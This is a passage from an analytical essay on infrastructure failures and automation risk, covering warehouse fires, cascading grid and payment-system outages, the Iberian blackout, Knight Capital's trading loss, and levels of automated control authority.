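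Even this small fire caused Ocado to lose about 300,000 orders, according to its *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021). The company estimated about £10 million in operating losses and another £10 million or so in write-offs and other costs, of which it expected insurance to cover about half. The site reopened within days, but Ocado did not expect to restore full capacity until the end of November, partly because it chose to add temporary safety measures. Counting only the burned equipment would have missed much of the loss.

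### How much of this depends on the routing software

The Erith fire followed a robot collision, which a routing or scheduling error could have caused. Ocado's statement gives no reason for the collision, so the cause could equally have been a mechanical fault. The Erith fire did far less damage than the one at Andover, which had nothing to do with routing. Once a fire has started, its growth depends on the fuel, the water and how easily firefighters can reach it. If a routing error had caused a collision and a fire at Andover in 2019, the building could have burned down just the same.

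The largest possible loss therefore depends on the building and its surroundings rather than on the task of routing robots, and the safeguards determine how much of that loss actually occurs. The worst the software can do directly is send a robot to the wrong place, but a robot in the wrong place can start a fire. Someone assessing the software would therefore also need to know what the building contains and who lives next to it.

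The software did affect the building's design, though. A traditional warehouse has aisles for forklift trucks, and the aisles also slow a fire by separating the racks. Ocado could do without them because its robots work from above, but this created a dense block of fuel that firefighters could not get into. Automation had removed some slack, much as Perrow would have expected, and made it harder to stop a fire before the building was lost. A safety assessment should therefore consider how a company will redesign its premises to suit the software.

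The Andover fire mostly fits the earlier definition of a local failure. The damage stayed on one site, the company had insurance, and its retail sales still grew by 10.3 per cent that year. The loss was less tolerable for some of the staff, because Ocado planned to cut 400 jobs as a result, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. Warehouse routing is thus a fairly containable use of AI even when several safeguards fail together, provided the building does not hold material that could kill people nearby. If it does, the owner can reduce the worst-case loss by storing less of the material or switching to a safer one, without changing the software.

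### Why average losses are a poor guide

Tom Roche, secretary of the Business Sprinkler Alliance, which campaigns for wider use of sprinklers, puts the average cost of a large warehouse fire at £5.9 million. The Andover fire cost about 19 times as much. Roche's average may have been calculated differently from the figure in Ocado's accounts, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

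A simple example shows why an average can hide the ceiling. Suppose one routing program makes 100 small mistakes a year that cost £1,000 each, and the layout of its building prevents any single mistake from costing more than £5,000. A second program makes no small mistakes, but each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire that destroys a £100 million site. Both have an expected loss of £100,000 a year:

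100 × £1,000 = £100,000

1/1,000 × £100,000,000 = £100,000

The largest single loss is 20,000 times greater with the second program. A site worth £200 million with a 1 in 2,000 chance of fire would also have the same average loss, so the average is not enough to work out the largest possible loss.

In practice the average would be even more misleading, because a company has to estimate it from experience. The second program has a 99 per cent chance of running for ten years without a fire (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99). Its record would then look perfect, while the first program would have cost £1 million. Even a company that ran the second program at 100 sites for ten years would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no fire. That calculation treats the sites as independent, which they would not be if they all shared one faulty model.

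Aguirre's proposal would exempt a system from strict liability if a risk analysis showed its expected harm to be negligible. Expected harm is an average weighted by probability. A system with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 10,000 people has an expected harm of one death per century. A regulator might well call that negligible but still be unwilling to allow the system without knowing what would prevent the accident. An exemption based on expected harm would be safer if it also required an estimate of the worst case.

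Averages are still useful to anyone who can spread the risk. An insurer that covers thousands of warehouses can pay for an occasional loss like Andover out of everyone's premiums. But Korn notes that underwriters who take a large share of the risk on a single building tend to use the maximum foreseeable loss, because they have more to lose. People who live beside a chemical store, or who all depend on one power grid, are in a similar position. The average is an especially poor guide for grids, because very large blackouts are more common than the typical blackout would suggest.

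## How a failure spreads from one part to the next

When a line on a power grid goes out of service, the power it was carrying shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail too. Perrow called systems like this tightly coupled, but he had no measure of how tight the coupling was. Engineers who study blackouts can partly measure it by estimating how many further failures each failure causes.

### The branching model

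Ian Dobson, an electrical engineer at Iowa State University, models cascading failures with a branching process, which can also describe how families grow or die out. Each failure is a parent, and the failures it causes are its children. The average number of children per parent is called λ (lambda). *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) proposes a way to estimate λ from records of cascades.

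Suppose λ is 0.5. One initial failure causes half a further failure on average, which causes a quarter of a failure, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

That gives 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Raising λ from 0.50 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 failures, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 10. If λ is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A real cascade still ends, either because it dies out early by chance or because no parts are left to fail.

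A single cascade can be much smaller or larger than the expected total. The table below assumes that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent chance events.

| λ | Expected total | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Chance of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Less than one in a billion |
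| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% |

Even when each failure causes an average of 0.99 further failures, more than a third of initial failures spread no further. A few enormous cascades raise the average size to 100 failures, because a cascade that grows by chance has hardly any tendency to shrink again.

When λ is exactly 1, the chance of at least *n* failures falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a cascade 100 times larger is only 10 times less likely. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. When λ is below 1, the same pattern holds up to roughly 2/(1 − λ)² failures; beyond that, larger cascades quickly become very rare. The cut-off is about 8 failures at λ = 0.5, 200 at 0.9 and 20,000 at 0.99.

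### What outage records show

Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, applied the model to nine years of records from a system with about 200 lines. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, used 14 years of records from a larger North American utility. They counted a new cascade after any gap of an hour or more between outages, and a new generation within a cascade after any gap of more than a minute. The 10,942 automatic outages formed 6,687 cascades, and 84 per cent of those ended with the first generation.

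These counts limit the average λ. Each of the 6,687 cascades began with at least one outage, so at most 10,942 − 6,687 = 4,255 outages came later. At least 2,426 came later, because there were 2,426 later generations with at least one outage each. Dividing both figures by the total of 10,942 outages puts the average λ between 0.22 and 0.39, which looks safely low.

The average is misleading, though, because λ changes during a cascade. Each outage weakens the grid, which makes the next one easier to cause. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found in the same records that the longer a cascade had lasted, the more likely it was to continue. The number of generations fitted a Zipf distribution, which is heavy-tailed, with the probability of *k* generations proportional to 1/*k*ˢ and *s* = 3.02. According to that fit, a cascade has a 17 per cent chance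 of continuing after its first generation, 52 per cent after its third and 82 per cent after its tenth.

If λ stayed at its average of 0.39, a cascade would have at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching ten generations (0.39⁹ ≈ 0.0002). Dobson's fit gives about 1 in 200. A grid operator who relied on the average would underestimate the chance of a cascade that long by a factor of more than 20.

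The chance that a cascade runs to ten or more generations also depends on conditions. Dobson put it at 3.7 per cent during storms, 0.4 per cent otherwise, and 1 per cent during peak hours. Part of the storm figure may not reflect spreading, because the method groups outages by time. If the wind brings down two unconnected lines within an hour, the method counts them as one cascade.

*Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) fitted a Zipf distribution to the number of lines lost in each cascade, with *s* = 2.56. A Zipf distribution has infinite variance when *s* is below 3. A real grid has a finite number of lines, so its variance is finite, but one extreme event can still outweigh years of ordinary ones in an average. The number of lines lost is only a rough measure of a blackout's size. Most of these cascades were too small to cut off any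 customers, and the records omit unmet demand.

Still, grids have an advantage over warehouses, where major fires are rare. Small cascades happen all the time and provide some information about large ones, provided the same pattern continues into the tail. Dobson calculates that about 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the chance of a large one to within a factor of 1.5. At this utility that would take about two years. (He gives 1.3 years, but he seems to have divided by the yearly number of outages instead of cascades.)

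### Networks that depend on each other

A power grid needs a telecommunications network to control it, and that network needs electricity from the grid. Suppose each failure in either network causes, on average, 0.5 further failures in its own network and 0.49 in the other. An engineer who studied only one network would measure λ as 0.5 and expect a total of 2 failures. But each failure causes 0.99 others across both networks, so the expected total is 100. In *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) account for this by replacing λ with a table of numbers, one for each way one type of failure can cause another.

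The physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied a more extreme case in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which *Nature* published the following year. Every node in network A depends on one node in network B, and the reverse. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some randomly chosen nodes in A fail.
2. Other nodes in A lose their connection to the main body of the network and stop working too.
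3. The partners of all these nodes in B fail, which cuts more of B's nodes off from its main body.
4. Their partners in A fail, and the damage passes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

For very large networks with random links, the outcome has a simple formula. If *p* is the fraction of A's nodes that survive the initial failure and *k* is the average number of links per node, the fraction *P* still working at the end satisfies

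*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

The formula for a single network is the same but without the square, and as a result a single network shrinks gradually as more nodes fail, while two dependent networks can collapse abruptly. With an average of four links per node, about 54 per cent of a single network still works after 39 per cent of its nodes have failed. With two dependent networks, 37 per cent of nodes still work after an initial failure of 38 per cent, but none work after an initial failure of 39 per cent. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, describes the same contrast.

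A single network withstands random failures better if a few of its nodes have very many links. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that this same feature makes two networks more fragile when they depend on each other.

The abrupt collapse relies on the strong assumption that a node fails as soon as its partner does. In practice, operators often install a buffer between the two. During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, for example, major banks' data centres kept running on backup generators. The model is more useful as a warning that dependence can remove the early signs of trouble than as a forecast for a particular grid.

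### Why a map of the connections is not enough

Buldyrev's model is topological, meaning it uses only the pattern of connections. But electricity flows over every available path at once, rather than spreading along connections one at a time, so losing one line can overload another far away.

Dobson and colleagues measured how far apart successive generations of outages were. In 23 per cent of cases the same line went out again, and in 17 per cent the next outage was on a neighbouring line. In the remaining 60 per cent it was further away, and half of all successive generations were more than 100 miles apart. A model in which failures pass only between neighbours would miss most of this spread. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph that is not the Actual Grid Topology* (2015) uses a graph that links two lines if an outage on one tends to lead to an outage on the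 other, wherever they are on the map.

Some connections only appear during a failure. *Reliability and Risk*, Roe and Schulman's book on managing linked infrastructure, gives the example of roads and railways, which normally run independently. If one fails at rush hour, its passengers can overload the other. Similarly, the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States closed airports that could no longer screen passengers and lowered the pressure in water pipes.

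*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) suggests that AI systems in closed or weakly connected settings probably pose less severe risks. This is surely right for a Go program, but the rule is harder to apply to a grid controller. A regulator could not tell whether the controller's setting is weakly connected by counting links on a diagram. Someone would have to examine how past outages affected the rest of the grid, or simulate outages.

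### The Bank of New York, November 1985

In a payment system, a failure spreads when a missed payment leaves the next bank short of money. Banks use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones and keep only a small balance in reserve. Suppose banks A, B, C and D each owe £100 million to the next bank in line, ending with bank E, and each has £30 million to spare. If A cannot pay, B can send C only £30 million. C adds its own £30 million and sends D £60 million, and D sends E £90 million. One bank's failure has made three others miss part of a payment. If B had held £100 million in reserve, it would have paid C in full, and C and D could then have paid in full too.

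In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US government bonds for the major Wall Street brokers. It received bonds from sellers and passed them to buyers over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's electronic transfer system. Whenever bonds arrived, Fedwire automatically took the payment from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve. The bank got the money back when it delivered the bonds to the buyer, so it was usually overdrawn only briefly.

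According to Ennis and Price (2015), in *Discount Window Lending*, the bank had recently installed software with a flaw that made it fail at 32,000 transactions. The bank reached that number on 20 November, a day of record volume, and the failure damaged the database that showed where each bond should go. On 21 November the bank could not deliver bonds, but they kept arriving and Fedwire kept charging the bank for them. The overdraft passed $20 billion by 2:15 in the afternoon and was close to $30 billion by 8:30 in the evening.

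The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept Fedwire open into the early hours so that the bank could deliver some bonds and borrow money elsewhere. It then lent the bank $22.6 billion overnight, one and a half times the bank's total assets and the largest such loan the Federal Reserve had ever made. The bank had also miscalculated its position and was overdrawn by another $1 billion.

Volcker (1985), the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress that if the Fed had refused to pay on the bank's behalf, other firms would have been short of cash, other banks would probably have gone into overdraft, and requests for emergency loans would have come from elsewhere. The next day provided a small test of this. The bank's computers were still not fully working, it ran up another $2 billion in debt by 11 a.m., and the New York Fed stopped accepting bonds for it for about an hour and a half. The New York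 Fed's president, E. Gerald Corrigan, later testified that some other firms became less willing and able to transfer bonds among themselves. The bank fixed its computers later that day and repaid the loan.

The direct cost was small compared with the sums involved. At the 7.5 per cent the bank paid, one night's interest on the loan comes to about $4.7 million. Nobody had lost the bonds, which secured the loan. But other firms needed the money that day, so a short delay could have done harm out of proportion to the eventual loss.

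Ennis and Price question whether the rescue was justified. They argue that everyone in the system had contracts with one another, so brokers could have demanded better backups or moved to a more reliable clearing bank. Brokers have less reason to do either if they expect the Federal Reserve to step in. This is a good argument about who should pay for prevention, but it does not show that the failure would have stayed local without the loan. Corrigan's testimony suggests that it would have spread.

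### The T2 outage, February 2025

Euro-area banks settle large payments through a system called T2, in total worth trillions of euros a day. A sister system, T2S, settles securities trades. On 27 February 2025, T2S stopped working at 08:07 and T2 at 10:15, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

The European Central Bank's (ECB's) *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* explains that a part in the storage hardware had failed together with its backup mechanism, a combination the vendor called unprecedented. The ECB and the national central banks that run the systems first suspected a fault in the shared database. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that they held off switching to the backup site because they feared copying the suspected error there. They found the hardware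 failure in the afternoon, began the switch shortly before 4 p.m. and resumed settlement at 6 p.m. An emergency channel had been open since 11:30, but banks had to enter each payment by hand, and only a few dozen went through.

The outage delayed welfare payments to more than 15,000 people in Greece, mostly elderly and poor, and many salaries and pensions in Austria. The next day was the end of the month and payday for many public-sector workers. If the outage had lasted into that day, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not arrived.

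The two failures spread differently. In 1985 one bank stopped sending payments while the others kept sending them, so the imbalance grew by the hour. In 2025 the hub, T2, stopped, and balances mostly froze. That probably made the T2 outage easier to recover from than an equally long failure at one large bank that was still receiving payments. But the outage reached everyone at once. A single average λ describes this badly, because an ordinary bank's failure may cause few others while the hub's failure affects the whole euro area.

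Figures for European finance as a whole are consistent with this. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs), counted 3,383 major computer incidents in 2025. Fewer than 18 per cent affected other financial firms, and only 30 affected more than a million transactions. The supervisors credit quick detection and good safeguards for limiting the impact, but warn about the quality of the data. They also note that many small banks share the same large suppliers, so one supplier's failure can produce dozens of incidents.

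### What slows the spread, and what it costs

Spare capacity can keep a failure from spreading. A power line running at half its limit can take over a neighbouring line's load, and a bank with money in reserve can pay its bills when others do not. Holding this slack costs money, because the owner could have put it to use. Software that schedules power stations or manages a bank's cash as cheaply as possible will tend to use up the slack, unless its designers set a minimum. The software could therefore raise λ even when it works as intended.

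Reserves also have to be where they are needed. Some payment systems require banks to set money aside in advance, and the ECB warns that too much of this can split up the available cash. The amounts have been small so far, about 1.3 per cent of banks' excess liquidity in December 2025. A worse problem is that a reserve helps others only if its owner will spend it. A bank that doubts it will be paid may hold back its own payments, which protects it but leaves the next bank short.

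**Central bank credit.** The 1985 loan was in effect a reserve that the Federal Reserve supplied after the failure. It let the bond market carry on but weakened banks' incentive to prevent such failures. Volcker thought a penalty rate might be appropriate for very large loans that a bank needs because of its own computer problems. The Federal Reserve (1995) reported that overdrafts during the day fell sharply after it began charging for them in April 1994. But overdrafts also keep payments moving, and if every bank waits for incoming money to avoid the charge, payments can get stuck.

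Protective relays on a power grid disconnect a faulty line within moments. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) describes the protection system as designed to quickly stop outages from spreading. But disconnecting an overloaded line shifts its load onto other lines, so a relay that protects one line can also help a cascade spread.

Operators can also split a grid into islands, sections that run on their own so that a failure in one cannot reach the next. Each island then has to balance its own supply and demand immediately, so every region needs power stations that a fully connected grid could do without. If a region that imports power becomes an island, it has to cut off some customers or risk a blackout, even if its neighbours have electricity to spare.

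A second data centre is expensive and sits idle much of the time, but it protects against fires, floods and hardware faults if it is far enough away from the first. After the attacks of September 2001, a critic quoted by Bank Systems & Technology faulted the Bank of New York for keeping its operations within a couple of blocks of each other. Distance does not help if the backup fails to start, as happened when Target2, T2's predecessor, broke down in October 2020. Operators had to move the system to another region, which took until about 10:30 at night, according to Finextra's *Target2 experiences total system failure*.

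Two sites must also share data. If they copy each other instantly, an error in one reaches the other, which is what the central banks feared in 2025. If they copy with a delay, switching sites can lose the most recent payments. When both run the same software, the second site offers little protection against a bad update. *Operational matters*, a presentation by an ECB official (Körner, 2026), reports that a change meant to make T2's logs easier to read slowed the system for almost five hours in November 2025. Another update caused two short outages in the summer of 2026, and the second delayed payments in Danish kroner as well as euros, as Reuters' *ECB payment system suffers second outage in a week* reported. The ECB (2026) announced in November that Sweden would also join T2. Countries that share the platform avoid the cost of running their own but are exposed to the same outages.

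## Time to harm and human response time

The central banks that run T2 took until the afternoon to find the failed hardware. They could afford to, because the worst consequences would only have begun on the next day's payday. Other failures do their damage before anyone has understood the first alarm. People can prevent the harm only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time to harm

The left side is the response time, and the right side is the time between the fault and the damage if nobody intervenes. An operator who notices a fault instantly will still be too late if diagnosing it takes too long.

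### How engineers calculate the deadline

In refineries and chemical plants, engineers call the time to harm the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* gives the definition from the international standard IEC 61508, which is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it from the alarm onwards:

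process safety time = (dangerous value − alarm value) / rate of change

They applied the formula to a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. Gas normally leaves one of its compressors at 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C, and the compressor's design limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute, the operator would have (120 − 80)/4 = 10 minutes to respond.

Industry guidance allows an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. The gas had 40°C to spare, so to leave the operator 20 minutes it could heat up by no more than 2°C a minute. When Akintoye and Harrow simulated a loss of refrigerant, the gas heated up faster than that. Two other simulated faults, one in pressure and one in liquid level, also left far less than 20 minutes. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safeguard in any of the three cases, so automatic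 shutdown would be needed instead.

Lowering the alarm threshold to 70°C would give the operator only a quarter more time, and because 70°C is just 8 degrees above normal, false alarms would probably become more common.

The standard measures time from the failure, whereas the formula measures it from the alarm. A briefing note from the Institute of Measurement and Control also counts from when the safety system triggers, because nobody may know when the fault began. Counting from the alarm is reasonable when designing one, but it assumes that the alarm works. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a level sensor failed, so no alarm warned the operators that a tank was filling up. The backup switch also failed, and the tank overflowed, leading to an explosion.

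Car engineers use a similar measure. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Suppose a fault in the power steering would push a car out of its lane in half a second. If the electronics detect the fault in 0.05 seconds and switch off the motor in another 0.1, they finish with 0.35 seconds to spare, when a driver would barely have noticed the fault.

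### How quickly drivers take over

Some automated cars rely on the driver to take over when the software reaches its limits. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of these take-overs, mostly in driving simulators. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 75 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 550 metres in 20.

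Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a take-over in the same experiment, and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone. Take-over time ends when the driver first intervenes, so a short time does not show that the driver steered or braked well. A carmaker also has to allow for slow drivers, and an average gives little information about them. Outside the laboratory, people may also follow a usually reliable system even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

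A driver can respond in seconds, while a plant operator may need 20 minutes, largely because the driver has less to work out. Braking is a practised action and is often right even if the driver does not know what went wrong. An operator usually has to find the fault before choosing a remedy, and the wrong remedy can make matters worse, as it did at Three Mile Island. A response time measured in one domain is therefore a poor guide to response times in another.

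### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel published its final report in March 2026 and presented the main findings in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

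Excessive voltage caused the 2025 Iberian blackout. It had never before brought down a European grid in this way. Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that coils, such as those in electric motors, absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage. Heavily loaded power lines absorb it too, but lightly loaded lines can produce it and push the voltage up. Reactive power cannot travel far without large differences in voltage, so operators have to correct the voltage near the problem.

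Wind and solar plants were supplying about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity, mostly from the south-west. Conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power automatically as the voltage changes, but only ten were doing so, fewer than usual, and few of these were in the south-west. Wind and solar plants can do this too, but Spanish rules had them keep their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.

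The collapse went as follows:

1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power and voltage on the grid oscillated twice, for a few minutes each time. Operators reconnected ten power lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations stopped, but these measures also raised the voltage.
2. From 12:32:00 the voltage climbed quickly. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and therefore absorbed less reactive power. Some rooftop solar panels disconnected themselves.
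3. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of overvoltage, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation.
4. Between 12:33:16 and 12:33:18 other wind and solar plants disconnected, and the grid lost another 1,655 megawatts.
5. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems started to cut off customers.
6. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. A direct-current link to France followed three seconds later.

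Each disconnection made the next more likely. The Granada transformer, for example, had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power (Albustami and Taha, 2025, *The Iberian Blackout*). Once it disconnected, that reactive power stayed on the grid and raised the voltage at other plants.

The operators had 24 seconds between the Granada disconnection and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco, and no other large plant disconnected in the first 19 seconds. About 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The rest could have helped, but staff had to switch the reactors by hand and could not connect them in time. Albustami and Taha report the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the voltage by then.

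Even the rules for recording incidents are written for slower events. According to a passage of the final report reproduced by the legal blog gruizlegal (2026), the European incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain the voltage was more than 10 per cent above its reference level for 16 seconds, so it did not count as a violation.

### Fast protection against the wrong danger

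Load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers, was fast enough. It starts when the grid's frequency drops, which normally means that power stations are supplying less than customers are using. The panel found that it worked as designed in both countries. But disconnecting customers removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and lightens the load on the lines, so Bialek concludes that load shedding tended to raise the voltage further. Its designers had planned for a shortage of power, but here overvoltage had caused the shortage.

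The devices that disconnected the power plants were fast too. Each protected its own plant from high voltage, but together they caused the grid to collapse. Some acted at voltages that the rules required plants to withstand, and some acted instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

### Two hours of warning

Nobody could have stopped the collapse by hand once it began, but there had been earlier signs of trouble. The panel dates the first significant voltage swings to 10:30, two hours before the blackout. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute, counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. Operators switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors and reconnected five lines.

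EPRI warns that such rapid switching can leave operators unsure of the state of the grid. The software that checks for dangers typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, and several switching actions between runs can make its last result out of date. The review also suggests that operators could have started hydroelectric stations, which start quickly and can help control voltage.

Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for that review and benefit from directing attention to the grid operator. The operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blames power stations that failed to control voltage as the rules required. It says its reactors worked correctly but could not make up for that failure. The panel's findings partly support both sides. Some conventional stations did not absorb as much reactive power as they should have, and the reactors were too slow because staff had to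 switch them by hand.

The operators thus had about two hours to prevent the blackout, but only if they recognised the danger, which was hard to do. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its high-voltage side was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435 and even below Portugal's stricter limit of 420. A plant's protection often responds to voltage measured inside the plant or on its local network, where grid operators generally cannot see it.

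### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had far more time but still failed to stop its software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the code that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. So when the eighth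 server received one of the new orders, it kept sending smaller orders without stopping.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

After the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders on the exchanges. In about 45 minutes, Knight bought or sold 397 million shares. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

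Senior staff saw the unusual positions building up at the opening, so they completed the first step, detection, almost at once. Diagnosis was slower because the positions appeared in an account that also collected trades from other sources, and staff could not quickly tell where they came from. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well and made the problem worse.

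Forty-five minutes is well above the 20 to 30 minutes that the process industries allow an operator to respond. People need enough time to stop a failure, but they also need information that points to the cause, or a way to stop the harm without knowing the cause. Knight's staff could have disconnected the router from the market without understanding the fault. The SEC faulted the company for having no clear guidance on when to do this. Disconnecting would have interrupted customers' business, so staff without such guidance may well have hesitated while they still hoped to fix the problem.

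The inequality at the start of this section fits harm that happens at the end of a countdown, such as an overheated compressor failing, but Knight's losses grew continuously. If they had grown at a constant rate, Knight would still have lost about $200 million with a response that took 20 minutes. In domains like this, the rate of loss matters more than any deadline.

### The case for automatic protection

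If harm arrives in seconds, even well-trained people cannot prevent it, so the safeguard has to be automatic. After the Iberian blackout, the panel recommended that grid operators switch shunt reactors automatically. According to EPRI, France already does this for about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and automatic controls switched 35 devices in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse.

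Automatic protection could have helped Knight too. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The positions reached more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

These examples support automatic protection, but not handing control to AI. An overvoltage relay compares a measurement with a fixed setting and disconnects the equipment if the voltage stays too high for too long. An engineer can test it over the full range of voltages it might measure. A neural network that manages a region's power plants would respond to thousands of measurements at once, and nobody could test every combination. It might perform worst in unusual conditions, which is when protection matters most. If it also acted within milliseconds,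 people could not catch its mistakes in time.

This argument is right about individual devices, but Spain's experience shows that simple devices can also fail as a group. Better checks could have caught the wrong settings at some plants, but the interactions between devices are a harder problem. Bialek writes that engineers generally understand how a single inverter (the device that connects a solar panel or wind turbine to the grid) behaves, but do not fully understand how thousands of them behave together. Similarly, a grid operator cannot learn how relays will affect one another by testing each one separately.

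Software could help here without controlling anything. Albustami and Taha developed a method that calculates whether the next event on a grid, such as the loss of one plant, would set off protection at other plants before the voltage controls could respond. They tested it on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. The method flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the time the relays take to act, and it never classified a plant as safe that then disconnected within that time. Such a warning gives operators minutes instead of seconds. These results come from simulations, though, and a real operator would need data on plants' settings, while Spain's operators could not see most rooftop solar systems.

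An automatic safeguard also needs a safe state to switch to. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* points out that a machine with a spinning motor is usually safe once the motor stops, unless the machine is an aeroplane in flight. An exchange can pause trading, and a five-second pause in one futures market helped halt the Flash Crash of 2010. A power grid has no equivalent, because switching everything off causes the blackout that operators are trying to avoid. A stop button is therefore good protection against faulty trading software but not against a faulty grid controller.

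The remaining option is to make the harm arrive more slowly, or to keep conditions further from the danger point. For the compressor, this would mean a machine that can withstand more heat, and for a grid it means more equipment ready to absorb reactive power. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that Red Eléctrica had already identified the need for renewable plants to control voltage and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules when the blackout happened. By May 2026, plants with a capacity of 14.5 gigawatts were offering this control, 6 gigawatts of it renewable, according to pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026). Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has also run the grid more cautiously, at a cost of €711 million by the end of April 2026, or about €2 million a day.

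## Advice, limited control and full control

In the Iberian blackout, Spain's grid operators had to switch reactors by hand, whereas Knight Capital's router traded for 45 minutes without anyone's approval. The two cases differ in actuator authority, which is how much a system's outputs change the world without a person's decision. Designers can limit this authority by having software only advise people, or by capping what it can do on its own.

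### A scale of authority

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ten levels of automation for undersea robots. The table groups these levels and adds examples from a power grid.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | An operator works from meter readings |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or just one | Software suggests connecting a reactor |
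| 5 | Acts if a person approves | It connects the reactor when the operator presses "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes it in time | It connects the reactor after 30 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs people always, on request, or only in cases it selects | It connects the reactor and records this in a log |
| 10 | Acts and ignores people | It connects the reactor, and the operator cannot intervene |

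The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most when the operator is busy. If nobody answers, a level 5 system does nothing and a level 6 system goes ahead.

Sheridan later worked with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens on a version that rates four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A program that hides unimportant alarms from an operator is highly automated in the early stages, even if it cannot operate any switches.

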